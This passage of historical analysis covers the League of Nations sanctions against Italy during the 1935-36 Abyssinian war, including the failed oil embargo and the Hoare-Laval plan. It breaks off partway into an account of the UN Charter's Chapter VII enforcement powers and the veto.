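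Ashley excludes blank answers and reports 94.1 percent in favour of economic measures and 74.2 percent in favour of military ones. He argues that election results also ignore people who do not vote. The comparison is weak, because the people who left the military question blank had filled in the rest of the form. Including them lowers support for military measures to 59 percent. When a member of Parliament claimed that three voters in four favoured military sanctions, Baldwin, by then Prime Minister, replied that some 6¾ million people had said yes on about 11½ million forms (Hansard, 1935).

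Supporters of the League wrote the ballot's questions and collected the answers, and people who disliked the League could ignore the form, so the respondents were not a random sample. Still, the ballot showed ministers that millions of voters wanted economic action against an aggressor and that fewer were willing to fight.

Sir Samuel Hoare, the new Foreign Secretary, told the League Assembly on 11 September that Britain stood with the League for "the collective maintenance of the Covenant in its entirety". According to *A Collective Risk*, a newspaper report of the speech, he cited the recent response of British public opinion as proof that the nation supported this policy. Headway (1935), the magazine of the League of Nations Union, took the speech as a promise to honour the Covenant in all circumstances.

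Hoare had committed Britain to collective action only on the condition that others shared the risks. Smith finds that the Cabinet rejected any proposal likely to lead to fighting with Italy in the Mediterranean. Ministers still hoped for Italian help against Germany, and Anthony Eden, now the minister for League affairs, was the only real League enthusiast among them. The Cabinet wanted to find out whether the League could stop an aggressor without using force.

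### A verdict without a vote

On 7 October the thirteen Council members other than the two parties agreed that Italy had "resorted to war in disregard of its covenants" under Article 12. The matter then went to the Assembly, where the president, Edvard Beneš, declined to hold a vote. He explained that each government had to give its own assent, which was in keeping with the 1921 resolutions. He invited those that disagreed to speak and took the others' silence as agreement. The minutes record no fifty-to-one vote, although *League of Nations Sanctions* gives that as the result, as later summaries often do.

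Aloisi protested against the procedure and pleaded self-defence, pointing to Abyssinia's mobilisation. He argued that a country which still had slavery could not claim equality with civilised states. He also asked why nobody had talked of sanctions after the League found breaches of the Covenant by Japan, and by Paraguay in its war with Bolivia. This was a fair description of the League's record, and Bolivia's delegate had made the same complaint, but it did not answer the charge against Italy.

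Austria, Hungary and Albania also dissented. Austria's delegate said that his country owed Italy gratitude for helping to protect Austrian independence, and warned that sanctions would hurt small economies. Hungary's delegate said that his country's finances depended on exports to Italy. Albania, which had a treaty of alliance with Italy, waited until the last day to announce that it could not take part.

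Some of the strongest support came from countries with little power to help. General Nemours of Haiti rejected the idea that a colonial war was not a real war, and warned the delegates that "one day we may be somebody's Ethiopia". Pierre Laval, the French prime minister, promised that France would meet its obligations, but added that he also had a duty arising from friendship with Italy.

### The five proposals

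The Assembly recommended that all members except Italy and Abyssinia set up a committee to co-ordinate their measures. On 11 October this Co-ordination Committee appointed a smaller Committee of Eighteen, which drew up the sanctions and supervised them. Neither committee could give orders, so they sent governments "proposals", which each government had to carry out through its own laws or decrees.

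Proposal I, adopted on 11 October, called on members to stop supplying Italy with weapons, warships, aircraft and poison gas, even under existing contracts, and to lift any bans on arms for Abyssinia. The text applied the ban only to Italy, although Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* describes it as a ban on arms for both countries. Singling out Italy was an improvement on Britain's arms ban of 1933, which had treated China and Japan alike. The proposal did Italy little harm, however, because Italy made most of its own weapons and Abyssinia had little money to buy any.

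Three days later, in Proposal II, the committee asked members to block loans, bank credits and share issues for the Italian government and for any public body, company or person in Italian territory. The ban also covered further payments under loans already agreed, but exempted payments to religious institutions and for humanitarian purposes.

Proposal III, adopted on 19 October, was the most damaging to Italy. Members were to stop importing goods from Italy and its possessions, except gold and silver bullion and coin, to cut off Italy's foreign earnings. If Italy could not sell or borrow abroad, it would have to pay for its imports in gold and would eventually run out.

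The committee decided to treat Italian goods that had passed through another country as Italian unless at least 25 percent of their value came from work done after they left Italy. For example, if a manufacturer bought Italian silk for 80 francs and sold it as scarves for 100, only 20 percent of the value was new, so the ban applied. If the scarves sold for 110 francs, the new share was 27 percent and they could enter. Early in 1936 a committee of experts advised that a much higher threshold, such as 50 percent, would be easier for customs officers to apply.

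Proposal IV, adopted the same day, banned the export to Italy of horses, mules, camels and other transport animals, rubber, tin, aluminium and its ores, iron ore, scrap iron, and metals such as chromium, manganese, nickel and tungsten. Ristuccia quotes the League's explanation that these goods were needed for war and "mainly exported" by League members. Oil, coal, pig iron and steel did not meet this test, and the committee left them for later discussion.

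The rule made sense because if members withheld something that outside suppliers had in plenty, only the members would lose. But it selected goods by whether the League could withhold them rather than by whether Italy could do without them. Winston Churchill later ridiculed the resulting list for including aluminium. *League of Nations Sanctions* quotes his remark that this was almost the only metal Italy produced in greater quantity than it needed. He also pointed out that members withheld iron ore and scrap while leaving Italy free to buy pig iron and steel billets.

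Proposal V was meant to carry out the promise in Article 16 that members would help one another bear the losses from sanctions. Governments were to replace Italian goods with similar goods from countries applying sanctions, and to negotiate with any country that had lost sales in Italy so that it could sell more elsewhere. Countries that had lost no sales of a product were not to demand the tariff concessions given to those that had. The proposal set no amounts and created no fund, so a country that lost its Italian market was entitled to negotiations but not compensation.

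The hardest argument was over states that stayed out of the sanctions and took the trade that others gave up. Nicolae Titulescu of Romania wanted members to penalise Austria and Hungary. Eden and others supported a plan to buy less from non-members in proportion to what they gained, but the committee dropped all reference to non-members, according to *Embargo on Key Products to Italy*, a newspaper report from Geneva. In the final text, governments agreed only to study the possibility of reducing imports from League members that did not take part. South Africa went further, promising to make no new trade agreements with them.

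Most governments were unwilling to start a second trade dispute to make the first one fairer. This was second-order free-riding, meaning that they declined to take on the burden of punishing states that had failed to punish Italy.

### Who complied

The bans on trade took effect on 18 November 1935, more than six weeks after the invasion. By the end of January 1936, governments had sent the League the replies summarised below.

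| Proposal | Governments accepting | Governments reporting it in force |
|---|---|---|
| I: arms | 52 | 50 |
| II: credit | 52 | 48 |
| III: imports from Italy | 50 | 44 |
| IV: selected exports to Italy | 51 | 47 |
| V: mutual support | 46 | not counted |

Apart from Italy and Abyssinia, the League had 56 members. Austria, Hungary and Albania refused to take part in the sanctions, as did Paraguay, which had given notice of leaving. The other 52 all accepted at least the arms ban, a remarkable degree of agreement given how governments had behaved over Japan.

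The sanctions had gaps, mostly small ones. Argentina and Uruguay were still waiting for their parliaments to approve the ban on Italian goods, and Guatemala had accepted all the sanctions in principle but had apparently not enforced any of them. The sanctions did not yet apply in Tangier or in the French and Spanish zones of Morocco. When one landlocked country explained that its customs officers could not control foreign ports, the experts replied that the officers could check goods at the land frontier.

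Switzerland applied only some of the sanctions. When it joined the League in 1920, the Council had recognised its neutrality because Switzerland promised to take part in economic measures (League of Nations, 1936). In October 1935 its delegate, Giuseppe Motta, said that this duty was not absolute and that the Swiss would judge for themselves which measures endangered their neutrality. Switzerland then applied the bans on arms, credit and selected exports but did not ban imports of Italian goods.

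The two most important outsiders were Germany and the United States. Before the war they had bought about a fifth of Italy's exports and supplied almost 30 percent of its imports. Germany had given notice of withdrawal from the League in 1933, and its membership ended on 21 October 1935, two days after the committee adopted the trade bans. The United States banned arms sales to both sides under its new Neutrality Act but left other trade legal, though President Roosevelt warned Americans that they traded with the belligerents at their own risk.

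### What the sanctions cost Italy

Italy had stopped publishing its trade figures, so the League's experts worked out its trade from other countries' returns. *Sanctions Policy* (1936), a report in New Zealand's Manawatu Standard, gives the first results in gold dollars (dollars at their value before the 1934 devaluation). In December 1935, 47 countries bought about 16.7 million dollars' worth of Italian goods, compared with 21 million a year earlier. In January, 39 countries bought less than 10 million dollars' worth, compared with 17.6 million.

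Britain gave up more trade with Italy than most members did. Its imports from Italy fell from $1,942,000 in January 1935 to $70,400 in January 1936, and its exports to Italy fell from $2,894,700 to $155,500. In April the League Secretariat reported that Italy's trade had nearly halved and that the countries applying sanctions had lost an average of 44 percent of their normal exports to Italy, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Effects of Sanctions* (1936). Much of this loss was in goods that members could still lawfully sell, but Italy had less money to buy them and was also retaliating against countries that applied sanctions.

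Austria's exports to Italy in December and January were about double those of a year earlier, and Hungary's also rose. German exports to Italy rose by about half in December but only slightly in January.

Italy's trade had halved, so the Manawatu Standard went too far in concluding that sanctions had failed to hurt Italy and had mainly hurt Britain. But the balance of trade gives that conclusion some support. Italy's trade deficit with the 47 countries fell from about 6.6 million dollars in December 1934 to about 4.7 million in December 1935. Italy was earning less from exports but also spending less on imports, so it did not need more gold to cover the gap. A comparison based on one month is weak evidence, and it leaves out the costs of shipping and the war.

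Preparing for the war drained Italy's gold about as fast as the sanctions later did. *League of Nations Sanctions* puts the Bank of Italy's gold reserves at 5.8 billion lire at the end of 1934, 3.9 billion on 20 October 1935 and 2.2 billion by August 1936. The bank therefore lost 1.9 billion lire in the ten months before the trade bans and 1.7 billion in the ten months that included them.

The comparison probably understates the effect of sanctions, because the government was also collecting gold from its own citizens. It took over private gold deposits, and in December the Queen led a campaign in which women gave up their wedding rings. Italy also had to devalue the lira in October 1936. The sanctions did damage, but most of it would have become serious only in a long war.

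### The army was faster

At the rate Italy was losing gold after October 1935, its reserves would have lasted until about September 1937. This projection is rough, because a government has difficulties well before its gold runs out. The Italian army took Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936, seven months after invading and 24 weeks after the trade bans began.

The campaign had started slowly. General Emilio De Bono took Aksum, about 65 kilometres inside Abyssinia, on 15 October, but did not capture Makale, just over 60 kilometres further south, until 8 November. Mussolini wanted the capital before the rains in June, partly to forestall any extension of the sanctions. He dismissed De Bono on 14 November and appointed Pietro Badoglio. On 28 December he authorised Badoglio to use gas "even on a vast scale". A week later he told him to suspend its use until the meetings in Geneva were over, unless it was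 militarily necessary.

Mussolini was paying attention to the League, then, but the threat of stronger measures later gave him a reason to win quickly. Ristuccia reports that Italy had been moving men and equipment to East Africa since January 1935 and had an army of more than half a million. Badoglio defeated three large Abyssinian armies totalling about 150,000 men, and at the end of March he broke the Emperor's remaining forces at Maychew. Haile Selassie left his capital on 2 May.

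### The end of sanctions and the retreat from Article 16

After Abyssinia's defeat, governments had to decide whether to keep sanctions they had adopted to stop the fighting. Keeping them would have meant trying to drive Italy out of a country it had already conquered, which would have taken much longer and perhaps required military force. On 10 June Neville Chamberlain publicly called continuing them "the very midsummer of madness". Eden, who had become Foreign Secretary after the outcry over the Hoare–Laval plan, told the Commons on 18 June that Britain would propose ending the sanctions.

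Haile Selassie addressed the Assembly in Geneva on 30 June. Italian journalists whistled and shouted when he began. He described the gas attacks on his people, reminded members of their promises, and asked what answer he should take home. He also asked them to refuse to recognise the conquest and to lend Abyssinia money to keep resisting. Only Abyssinia voted for the loan. On 4 July the Assembly opened the way to ending the sanctions, and they stopped on 15 July. Britain agreed in April 1938 to recognise Italian rule, so even non-recognition held up less well than it had over Manchukuo.

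*Reassessing the topic of oil sanctions in the Second Italo-Abyssinian War, 1935–1936* (Indra, 2024) summarises the historian George Baer's view that joint action worked for half a year but was bound to fail because members had joined in for different reasons. The speeches of October 1935 support the claim that their reasons differed. Haiti feared becoming the next victim, the British Cabinet was testing the League and answering its voters, and Laval hoped to keep Italy's friendship. The claim that failure was inevitable is harder to show, because the coalition held until Italy won and nobody knows how long it would have lasted if Abyssinia had survived into a second year.

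On 1 July 1936 the foreign ministers of seven smaller European states (Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland) issued a joint statement in Geneva. They said that as long as members applied the Covenant incompletely and inconsistently, their governments would have to take this into account when applying Article 16. They thus made their own duty under the article depend on how other members performed theirs, without renouncing it.

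All seven had applied at least some of the sanctions. They had given up trade and risked angering a great power, and Italy had conquered Abyssinia anyway. They also had to consider Germany, a stronger neighbour, which had sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March. If the League next imposed sanctions on Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands would be within easy reach of its army, and they now had little reason to expect others to defend them.

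In May 1938 the League Council took note that Switzerland, citing its neutrality, would no longer take part in sanctions of any kind. In July, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden declared at Copenhagen that they no longer regarded sanctions as compulsory for any League member.

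## Why oil was left out, and whether an oil embargo would have stopped Italy

League members left oil off their list of banned exports, although it was one of the imports Italy could least do without. Italy's lorries, aircraft and warships ran on petroleum products. In 1935 the country used about 3.5 million tons of petroleum, while its own wells produced only about 16,000 tons of crude. Governments discussed an oil embargo from October 1935 to March 1936 but never set a date for one.

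The British Cabinet approved the idea in principle on 9 October, six days after the invasion, according to Ristuccia. A week later ministers were much less confident. Britain had asked Laval to promise military support if Italy attacked the British fleet. He promised it only if the attack clearly resulted from measures "decided upon in common", and suggested that Mussolini could fairly call Britain's naval reinforcements a provocation. Hoare then told Eden, in a letter quoted by Smith, to go slowly at Geneva while Britain still risked "being stabbed in the back". Laval gave a satisfactory assurance on 18 October, but the Cabinet never fully trusted it.

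### Proposal IVA

The Committee of Eighteen returned to oil on 2 November because the Spanish delegate, Cantos, complained that he could not explain to his country's exporters why they had to stop selling iron ore to Italy when anyone could sell Italy finished steel. Riddell, the Canadian delegate, then proposed extending the embargo to petroleum, coal, iron and steel, and this became Proposal IVA.

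The minutes, which Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs published in 1936, show that the delegates reached agreement by making the embargo conditional. Riddell's draft would have let it start once enough governments had accepted the principle. Robert Coulondre of France said he took this to mean that nothing would happen until the outside countries whose help was necessary had joined, and he noted that one of them produced a great deal of oil. The Soviet Union and Romania, which both exported oil, accepted the proposal on that understanding. The text adopted on 6 November postponed the embargo until "the conditions necessary to render this extension effective" existed, which in practice meant that League members were waiting for the United States.

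Two delegates saw problems with this. Suetens of Belgium warned that Italy, knowing an embargo might come, would buy as much as it could beforehand. García Oldini of Chile thought the announcement would encourage outsiders to expand their sales, and wanted to find out what they intended before adopting anything. Both objections were sound, and the committee answered neither. Although the embargo had no starting date, the committee granted Yugoslavia an exception for 1,600 wagons a year of lignite, a soft coal that people near the Italian border burned for heating.

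Canada soon disowned its delegate's proposal. On 2 December Ernest Lapointe, the acting Secretary of State for External Affairs, told the press that Riddell had expressed only a personal opinion. Canada would go along with economic measures that nearly all the participating countries accepted, but would not take the initiative.

### American oil

The American government had no legal power to stop oil exports, because the Neutrality Act of 1935 covered only arms. On 15 November the Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, condemned the growing trade in "essential war materials", including oil, as contrary to the government's policy. This appeal to exporters became known as the "moral embargo". Companies that ignored it faced no penalty.

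Before the war the United States had been a minor supplier, providing an average of 6.6 percent of Italy's petroleum between 1931 and 1934. By February 1936 the League's oil experts were reporting a "very large increase" in American supplies over the previous few months. They also found that the United States had far more oil available for export than Italy was likely to need.

Exporters had good reason to sell. The Italian wholesale price index for oil products rose 41 percent between June and November 1935, from 85.1 to 120.3, although higher taxes and a new state import monopoly may account for part of this. Two accounts differ on the role of the large oil companies, but in both Italy could still buy oil. Felice Guarneri, whom Ristuccia describes as Italy's trade minister, later wrote that all the large oil companies operating in Italy had promised to keep supplying it on normal terms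 even under a League embargo. According to the American economist Charles Kindleberger, the large companies obeyed Washington, and small ones hired tankers to take over the business. Ristuccia points out that Kindleberger cited no evidence for this and wrongly believed that the League had imposed an oil embargo.

In early 1936 the Roosevelt administration asked Congress for a broader law that would have let the president restrict any export that helped sustain a war. Isolationist senators forced the administration to withdraw the request. On 12 February the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted only to extend the existing law, and Roosevelt signed the extension on 29 February. He again urged exporters to keep their sales of war materials to roughly peacetime levels.

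Historians disagree about whether the League could have won American co-operation on an oil embargo. Smith doubts that the administration could have persuaded oil companies to give up the profits. Ristuccia believes that Britain and France could have won American co-operation if they had wanted it, but he calls this a personal opinion. The best evidence for his view is that Hull called for voluntary restraint nine days after the League committee adopted Proposal IVA, but Congress later refused to make it compulsory.

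### Britain's fear of fighting alone

British ministers feared that an oil embargo would work, because Mussolini might then attack Britain rather than give up his war. On 25 November General Garibaldi, Mussolini's personal representative, brought peace terms to the Foreign Office and warned that an oil embargo would drive Mussolini to a desperate act. Italians were also spreading rumours of a raid on British forces. Although the threats were plainly part of the bargaining, ministers could not dismiss them as bluff, because British intelligence had found serious preparations for war in the Mediterranean.

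Britain would probably have won such a war, but its ministers expected to fight alone at first. The next day a committee of ministers and service chiefs heard that the fleet's anti-aircraft ammunition would not last a long campaign. Malta's harbour was exposed to Italian bombers, so the fleet needed the French ports of Toulon and Bizerta, which France had not yet made available. The French had not manned the anti-aircraft defences at Toulon, and their commanders said they could not begin to mobilise until after an attack. On 27 November the Foreign Office pointed out that Italy could store three or four months' supply of oil, and that those would be the months when "our weakness is greatest".

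Germany worried the Cabinet even more than Italy did. The service ministers warned that the Italian air force could do enough damage to set back Britain's preparations in Europe and the Far East. Baldwin asked who would face Hitler if aggression succeeded and the League lost its credibility. The same question would arise if a war with Italy weakened the British navy.

France had similar reasons to avoid a quarrel with Italy, and it shared a border with Germany. In April 1935 Italy had joined Britain and France in the Stresa front, an understanding meant to contain Germany, and the French and Italian armies had made their own agreement. The French public was divided. A socialist dockers' union told its members not to handle cargoes for Italy, while right-wing deputies protested against punishing Italy when nobody had punished Germany for bringing back conscription. Laval argued that the French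 would not support stronger measures until Mussolini had rejected every reasonable offer.

British and French representatives were due to discuss the risks of an oil embargo on 29 November. Laval, citing a ministerial crisis, put the meeting off until 6 December. His delays slowed the embargo, but they suited most of the British Cabinet. Neville Chamberlain was an exception. At a meeting of ministers on 29 November, he argued that Britain should take the lead if necessary, because the Americans would refuse to help in future if the League failed to act on Hull's initiative.

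On 2 December the Cabinet agreed to support an oil embargo but not to set a date for it. Hoare proposed this compromise and told his colleagues he would press Laval for a settlement on his way to a holiday in Switzerland. According to Smith, ministers saw the Paris talks as their best hope of never having to impose the embargo.

### The Hoare–Laval plan

Hoare reached Paris on 7 December. Laval told him that Mussolini regarded an oil embargo as a military measure and would respond in kind. Laval said France would not oppose the embargo, but he saw no reason to set even a distant date for it until conciliation had failed. He rang Mussolini several times during the talks. Hoare persuaded Laval to agree to talks between the British and French armies and air forces, and by the next evening the two men had settled on peace terms.

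Under the plan, Abyssinia would cede the eastern part of Tigre province, including Adowa, and land along its borders with Eritrea and Italian Somaliland. In return, it would receive an outlet to the sea, preferably the Italian port of Assab and a strip of land leading to it. Italy would also get exclusive economic rights in a large zone of southern Abyssinia. The zone would formally remain under the Emperor, but Italians would hold the largest share of posts in a League assistance scheme there. Smith estimates that this would have given Italy virtual control of another third of the country.

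Two Paris newspapers published the terms on 9 December. The Cabinet disliked them but was unwilling to disown Hoare, and on 10 December the two governments sent the plan to Rome and Addis Ababa. The British government had won an election a month earlier on a promise to uphold the Covenant, and the public reacted furiously. One member of Parliament received four hundred angry letters in one morning. *The Times* ran an editorial called "A Corridor for Camels" after learning that France intended to stop Abyssinia from building a railway to its new port. On 18 December the Cabinet decided that Hoare had to resign.

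The same day, the Abyssinian delegate, Wolde Mariam, asked the League Council whether the Covenant allowed the League to beg a state that had broken it to accept much of its victim's territory. He said his country was not asking anyone to fight for it, only to help it get better weapons to defend itself. The next day the Council thanked Britain and France for their suggestions and declined to express an opinion on them.

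The plan failed, but it delayed the oil embargo by at least six weeks. The Committee of Eighteen had been due to consider a starting date on 12 December. Instead, Eden and Laval told it that their proposals were for the League to judge, and it did not take up oil again until 22 January. By then Eden was Foreign Secretary, and on 15 January the Cabinet had forbidden him to propose an embargo, though he could support an inquiry into whether one would work. Ristuccia writes that the League abandoned Proposal IVA in January, but in its resolution of 22 January the committee gave the proposal as its reason for setting up that inquiry.

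### What the oil experts found

Experts from eleven countries, including Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Romania, met in Geneva from 3 to 12 February 1936. They considered only whether an embargo could keep Italy from getting most of the oil it needed, not the financial cost to Italy.

They began with Italy's oil stocks. At the end of 1934 Italy had 400,000 to 500,000 tons, enough for six weeks to two months. In 1935 it bought about 3.8 million tons and used about 3.5 million, which added 300,000 tons to its reserves. Stocks may have grown by another 50,000 tons in January 1936, as Suetens had feared. Italy then had enough for about two and a half to three months, with another half-month's supply at sea.

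The report, which Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs reprinted, reached these conclusions:

- An embargo that every supplier joined would take about three to three and a half months to become fully effective.
- An embargo by the countries applying sanctions would be effective if the United States limited its exports to Italy to their normal level before 1935.
- If those countries acted alone, they would only make it harder and more expensive for Italy to buy oil.
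- The embargo should also cover industrial alcohol and benzol, which could replace some petrol.
- A ban on carrying oil to Italy would have the same weakness as a ban on selling it, because Italy could transport about half its needs in its own tankers and hire foreign ships for the rest.
- The most practical shipping ban would forbid tankers to sail to Italy and forbid their sale to countries outside the embargo.
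- Governments would need to block indirect routes, especially through free ports.

Under the second conclusion, American oil could still have reached Italy, but the United States had supplied very little before 1935. Its share was 6.6 percent, or about 165,000 tons a year, less than a twentieth of what Italy used in 1935. The experts therefore thought it would make little difference whether the Americans stopped their exports or returned them to normal levels. Lubricating oil was the main exception, because almost half of Italy's supply normally came from the United States.

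Shipping would have been difficult to control. Italy would have needed more than 225,000 gross tons of foreign tankers to fetch all its oil from the Gulf of Mexico. Germany had about 90,000 tons of suitable ships, and the United States had between 300,000 and 500,000 tons outside its coastal trade. Even if League members had forbidden their tankers to sail to Italy, the owners could have chartered them to American companies, which could then have sent their own ships to Italy.

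### The last attempt

On 21 February the Foreign Office received a personal appeal for help from Haile Selassie, who was desperate enough to suggest placing his country under a British mandate. The next day Eden urged the Cabinet to support an oil embargo even if it proved ineffective. He thought that if it failed, the League could try something stronger, such as forbidding its members' ships to sail to Italy.

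The Cabinet discussed his paper on 26 February. Smith finds that ministers by then had little fear of a sudden Italian attack. They were still divided, so fear of war cannot have been their only reason for hesitating. Opponents now argued that an embargo would not work, would do lasting harm to British trade with Italy, and might drive Mussolini towards Hitler. Supporters replied that even an embargo with gaps would use up Italian gold.

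Baldwin settled the matter mainly on political grounds. He said refusing to support the embargo would be disastrous for his position and the government's, because voters had shown they wanted to try the League system. Eden could therefore support an early embargo at Geneva, but he was not to take the lead. Two ministers, Viscount Monsell of the Admiralty and Walter Runciman of the Board of Trade, had their dissent recorded.

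At the Committee of Eighteen on 2 March, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, the new French foreign minister, proposed another appeal to Italy and Abyssinia to make peace before the committee went any further. Eden agreed to this delay but said that Britain favoured an oil embargo and would join one if the other main suppliers and carriers in the League did the same. Unlike in November, he did not make British participation depend on the United States. The committee adjourned on 4 March without setting a date for an embargo.

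Eden told the Cabinet the next day that Mussolini had threatened to leave the League and abandon both the Locarno treaties and his military agreement with France if the League cut off Italy's oil. Under Locarno, Britain and Italy had guaranteed the demilitarised zone in the Rhineland, which protected France and Belgium from a German attack. Flandin wanted to know whether Britain would still help France defend the zone if Italy withdrew. The Cabinet was impatient with the question and put off answering it.

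The effort to impose an oil embargo was already failing when German troops marched into the Rhineland on 7 March, because France had blocked it five days earlier. Eden told the French ambassador he was certain France would do nothing to make the situation more difficult, in effect warning him against using force. The crisis ended the embargo effort and occupied the League powers until the end of March, when the Italians defeated the Emperor's last large army.

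### Why Britain did not close the Suez Canal

Closing the Suez Canal would not have required American help. Italian troops and supplies passed through it on their way to East Africa, and British forces were stationed in Egypt. If the canal had been closed, Italian ships would have had to take the much longer route around Africa. According to the historian Esmonde Robertson, whom Ristuccia quotes, the Admiralty believed that closing the canal would by itself force Italy to give in.

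Hoare and Laval ruled out closing the Suez Canal to Italian ships in the autumn of 1935 because they thought it could lead to war. British forces would have had to stop the ships, including troopships, and Italy might have fought to get them through. Closure also faced a legal objection, because an 1888 convention guaranteed ships of all countries passage through the canal in war and peace. Article 16 might have given League members an answer to that objection, but it did not oblige any of them to use force. Robertson adds that Hoare and Laval admired Mussolini and feared that his fall would bring the Communists to power.

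American oil exports therefore explain only part of what happened. Britain could have cut off Italy's army without American help but chose not to take the risk. Baldwin told the Cabinet in February that he would never agree to anything like a blockade.

### Would an oil embargo have worked?

Frank Walters, a former League official, wrote in his 1952 history of the organisation that an Italian army without oil "would have had no choice but to retreat". The Italians relied on aircraft, tanks and lorries, while most of their opponents moved on foot. Mussolini seems to have agreed. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, recalled Mussolini telling Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him to leave Abyssinia "within a week".

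The remark is good evidence that Mussolini feared an oil embargo, but it cannot be literally true of an ordinary ban on sales. Italy had months of oil in storage, and its forces in East Africa used only 20,000 to 30,000 tons a month, at most about a tenth of national consumption. If the government had reserved every ton for those forces, the stocks at the end of 1935 would have lasted them about two years or more. They were less secure than this suggests, because much of the oil may have been the wrong kind and the ships supplying them also needed fuel. Still, factories and motorists in Italy would have run short long before the army did. Walters was right about an army without oil, but a ban on sales would not quickly have left Italy's army in that position.

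An embargo's effect on the war also depended on when it began. If every supplier had joined one on 18 November, when the other trade bans began, the experts' estimate implies that it would have become fully effective between mid-February and early March, while Marshal Badoglio was defeating the armies in northern Abyssinia. Starting on 12 December would have delayed the full effect until the second half of March, just before he broke the Emperor's army. Starting on the day the experts finished their report would have delayed it until the second half of May, after Italy had captured Addis Ababa. Delay had seemed less dangerous in the autumn because many observers expected the conquest to take up to three years.

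In a 1997 working paper, Ristuccia considers whether an embargo could have forced Mussolini to stop by causing economic collapse at home. He imagines that the League had banned exports of coal and crude oil to Italy from November 1935 until the sanctions ended, and that every country except Germany and the United States had obeyed. He assumes that Germany supplied no more coal than it actually did and that the Americans kept their oil sales to peacetime levels. He does not expect the embargo to change the fighting directly, because he thinks the army already had enough supplies to win.

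Italy could have managed a coal shortage. Ristuccia estimates that it needed about 11 million tons between November and June. German deliveries, domestic mines and the state railways' stocks would have provided 8.6 million, leaving a gap of 22 percent. But industry and transport needed only 6.4 million tons, and most of the rest went on heating. Italians would have had a cold winter, but the government could have kept factories running by making people use less coal and cutting back on building. Mussolini had already halted new construction in August 1935.

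Ristuccia uses monthly data from January 1930 to December 1935 to estimate how much crude oil Italian industry needed per unit of output. He models monthly changes in the logarithm of the ratio of crude imports to industrial output. The model takes into account earlier changes in that ratio, the price of oil relative to wages, the price of other imports, the amount of industrial equipment per unit of output, and the season. It also allows for stockpiling as war and then sanctions became likely. The model accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in the data.

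He then uses it to estimate demand for crude from March 1936, when he expects the embargo to start affecting production. He compares this with an American supply of 11,415 tons a month. The table gives his estimates in tons, with the totals added.

| Month in 1936 | Demand at existing prices | Demand if oil's relative price doubled | Assumed American supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 22,940 | 11,255 | 11,415 |
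| April | 8,400 | 5,109 | 11,415 |
| May | 31,656 | 23,104 | 11,415 |
| June | 0 | 0 | 11,415 |
| Total | 62,996 | 39,468 | 45,660 |

At existing prices, American crude would have covered 72 percent of demand, and Ristuccia estimates that industrial production would have fallen by 28 percent. But the Italian government controlled oil prices and wages. If it had doubled the price of oil relative to wages, industry would have used less oil, and output would have dropped only slightly, in May.

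The estimated effect of an embargo depends on what counts as a peacetime supply. Ristuccia uses the highest monthly figure for American crude since 1929, from August 1934, although Italy imported none in the other eleven months of the year to June 1935. The average since 1930 was about 2,000 tons a month. At that level, Italy would have had about a fifth of the crude it needed even after the price doubled, and Ristuccia estimates that industrial production would have fallen by 80 percent. The American promise to keep to normal trade was therefore too vague for the League to rely on.

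The monthly estimates are not very convincing. Demand falls by almost two-thirds in April, nearly quadruples in May and falls to zero in June, although Italian factories still needed oil. The zero for June also makes the embargo look weaker. Without that zero, American crude would have covered only 54 percent of demand at existing prices, and 87 percent with the price doubled.

A more serious limitation is that the model covers only crude oil. Italy had little refining capacity and bought most of its petroleum as finished products such as petrol and fuel oil. Its customs figures show crude imports of 219,991 tons in 1935, less than 6 percent of the 3.8 million tons of petroleum that the League's experts thought it bought. These figures leave out some oil, including crude for refineries in the free ports of Fiume and Trieste, so the true share was higher. But a ban on crude alone would have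 left Italy free to buy the fuels that its lorries and ships used. Proposal IVA covered those fuels as well, and Ristuccia says the effect of banning them needs further research.

His conclusion that a League-only embargo would have failed is still persuasive, but his model doesn't support it, because every version assumes that the Americans limit their exports to some extent. Without those limits, the United States could have replaced whatever League members refused to sell, as the experts had already found in February 1936. An embargo on all petroleum, with the United States keeping its total exports near their old level, would have been much more damaging than the one he modelled. To affect the war, it would have had to start by about December 1935, when Hoare and Laval were in Paris negotiating a settlement that they hoped would make an embargo unnecessary.

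## Korea, 1950: the UN Charter's enforcement system and its first large test

League members had interpreted Article 16 in ways that released them from their duty to act. The governments that planned the United Nations during the Second World War wanted to prevent this, so they gave the Security Council the power to decide for all members when to act against a state and what they had to do. Fifty states signed the UN Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, and it came into force on 24 October.

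### One body decides for all

The Covenant had left some wars lawful, but in Article 2(4) of the Charter, members agree not to threaten or use force against any state's territory or independence. Article 24 makes the Security Council primarily responsible for keeping the peace, and in Article 25 members agree to carry out its decisions. In 1945 the Council had eleven members. China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States held permanent seats. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, elected the other six to two-year terms.

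The Council's powers of enforcement are in Chapter VII:

- Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then either recommend measures or decide on them.
- Under Article 41, it can order members to cut trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations with a state.
- Under Article 42, it can use air, sea or land forces if it considers those measures inadequate.
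- In Article 43, members promise to make forces available to the Council under special agreements, to be negotiated "as soon as possible".
- Under Article 51, a state that suffers an armed attack may defend itself, and others may help it, until the Council has taken the necessary measures.

The Security Council can act once it finds a threat to the peace, so it does not have to name an aggressor, which had caused the League so much difficulty. But the Charter is weaker than the Covenant in that members do not have to impose sanctions until the Security Council decides on them, which it may never do. Their duty under Article 16 of the Covenant did not depend on a decision by the League Council.

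Suppose that Ardia again invades Belmar, and the Security Council orders an embargo on Ardia. Distant Dorvia must stop trading with Ardia even though it still believes that Belmar fired first. Corland must stop selling it coal. Corland may consult the Council about its losses under Article 50, but nobody has promised to compensate it. Now suppose that Ardia is the ally of a permanent member, which votes against the embargo. Dorvia and Corland then have no duty to act, however clear the evidence against Ardia.

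### Who wanted the veto

This second outcome follows from Article 27(3). Decisions on anything other than procedure originally needed seven of the Council's eleven votes (nine of fifteen since 1965), including those of all five permanent members. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement. A permanent member can therefore block sanctions against itself or any ally or client.

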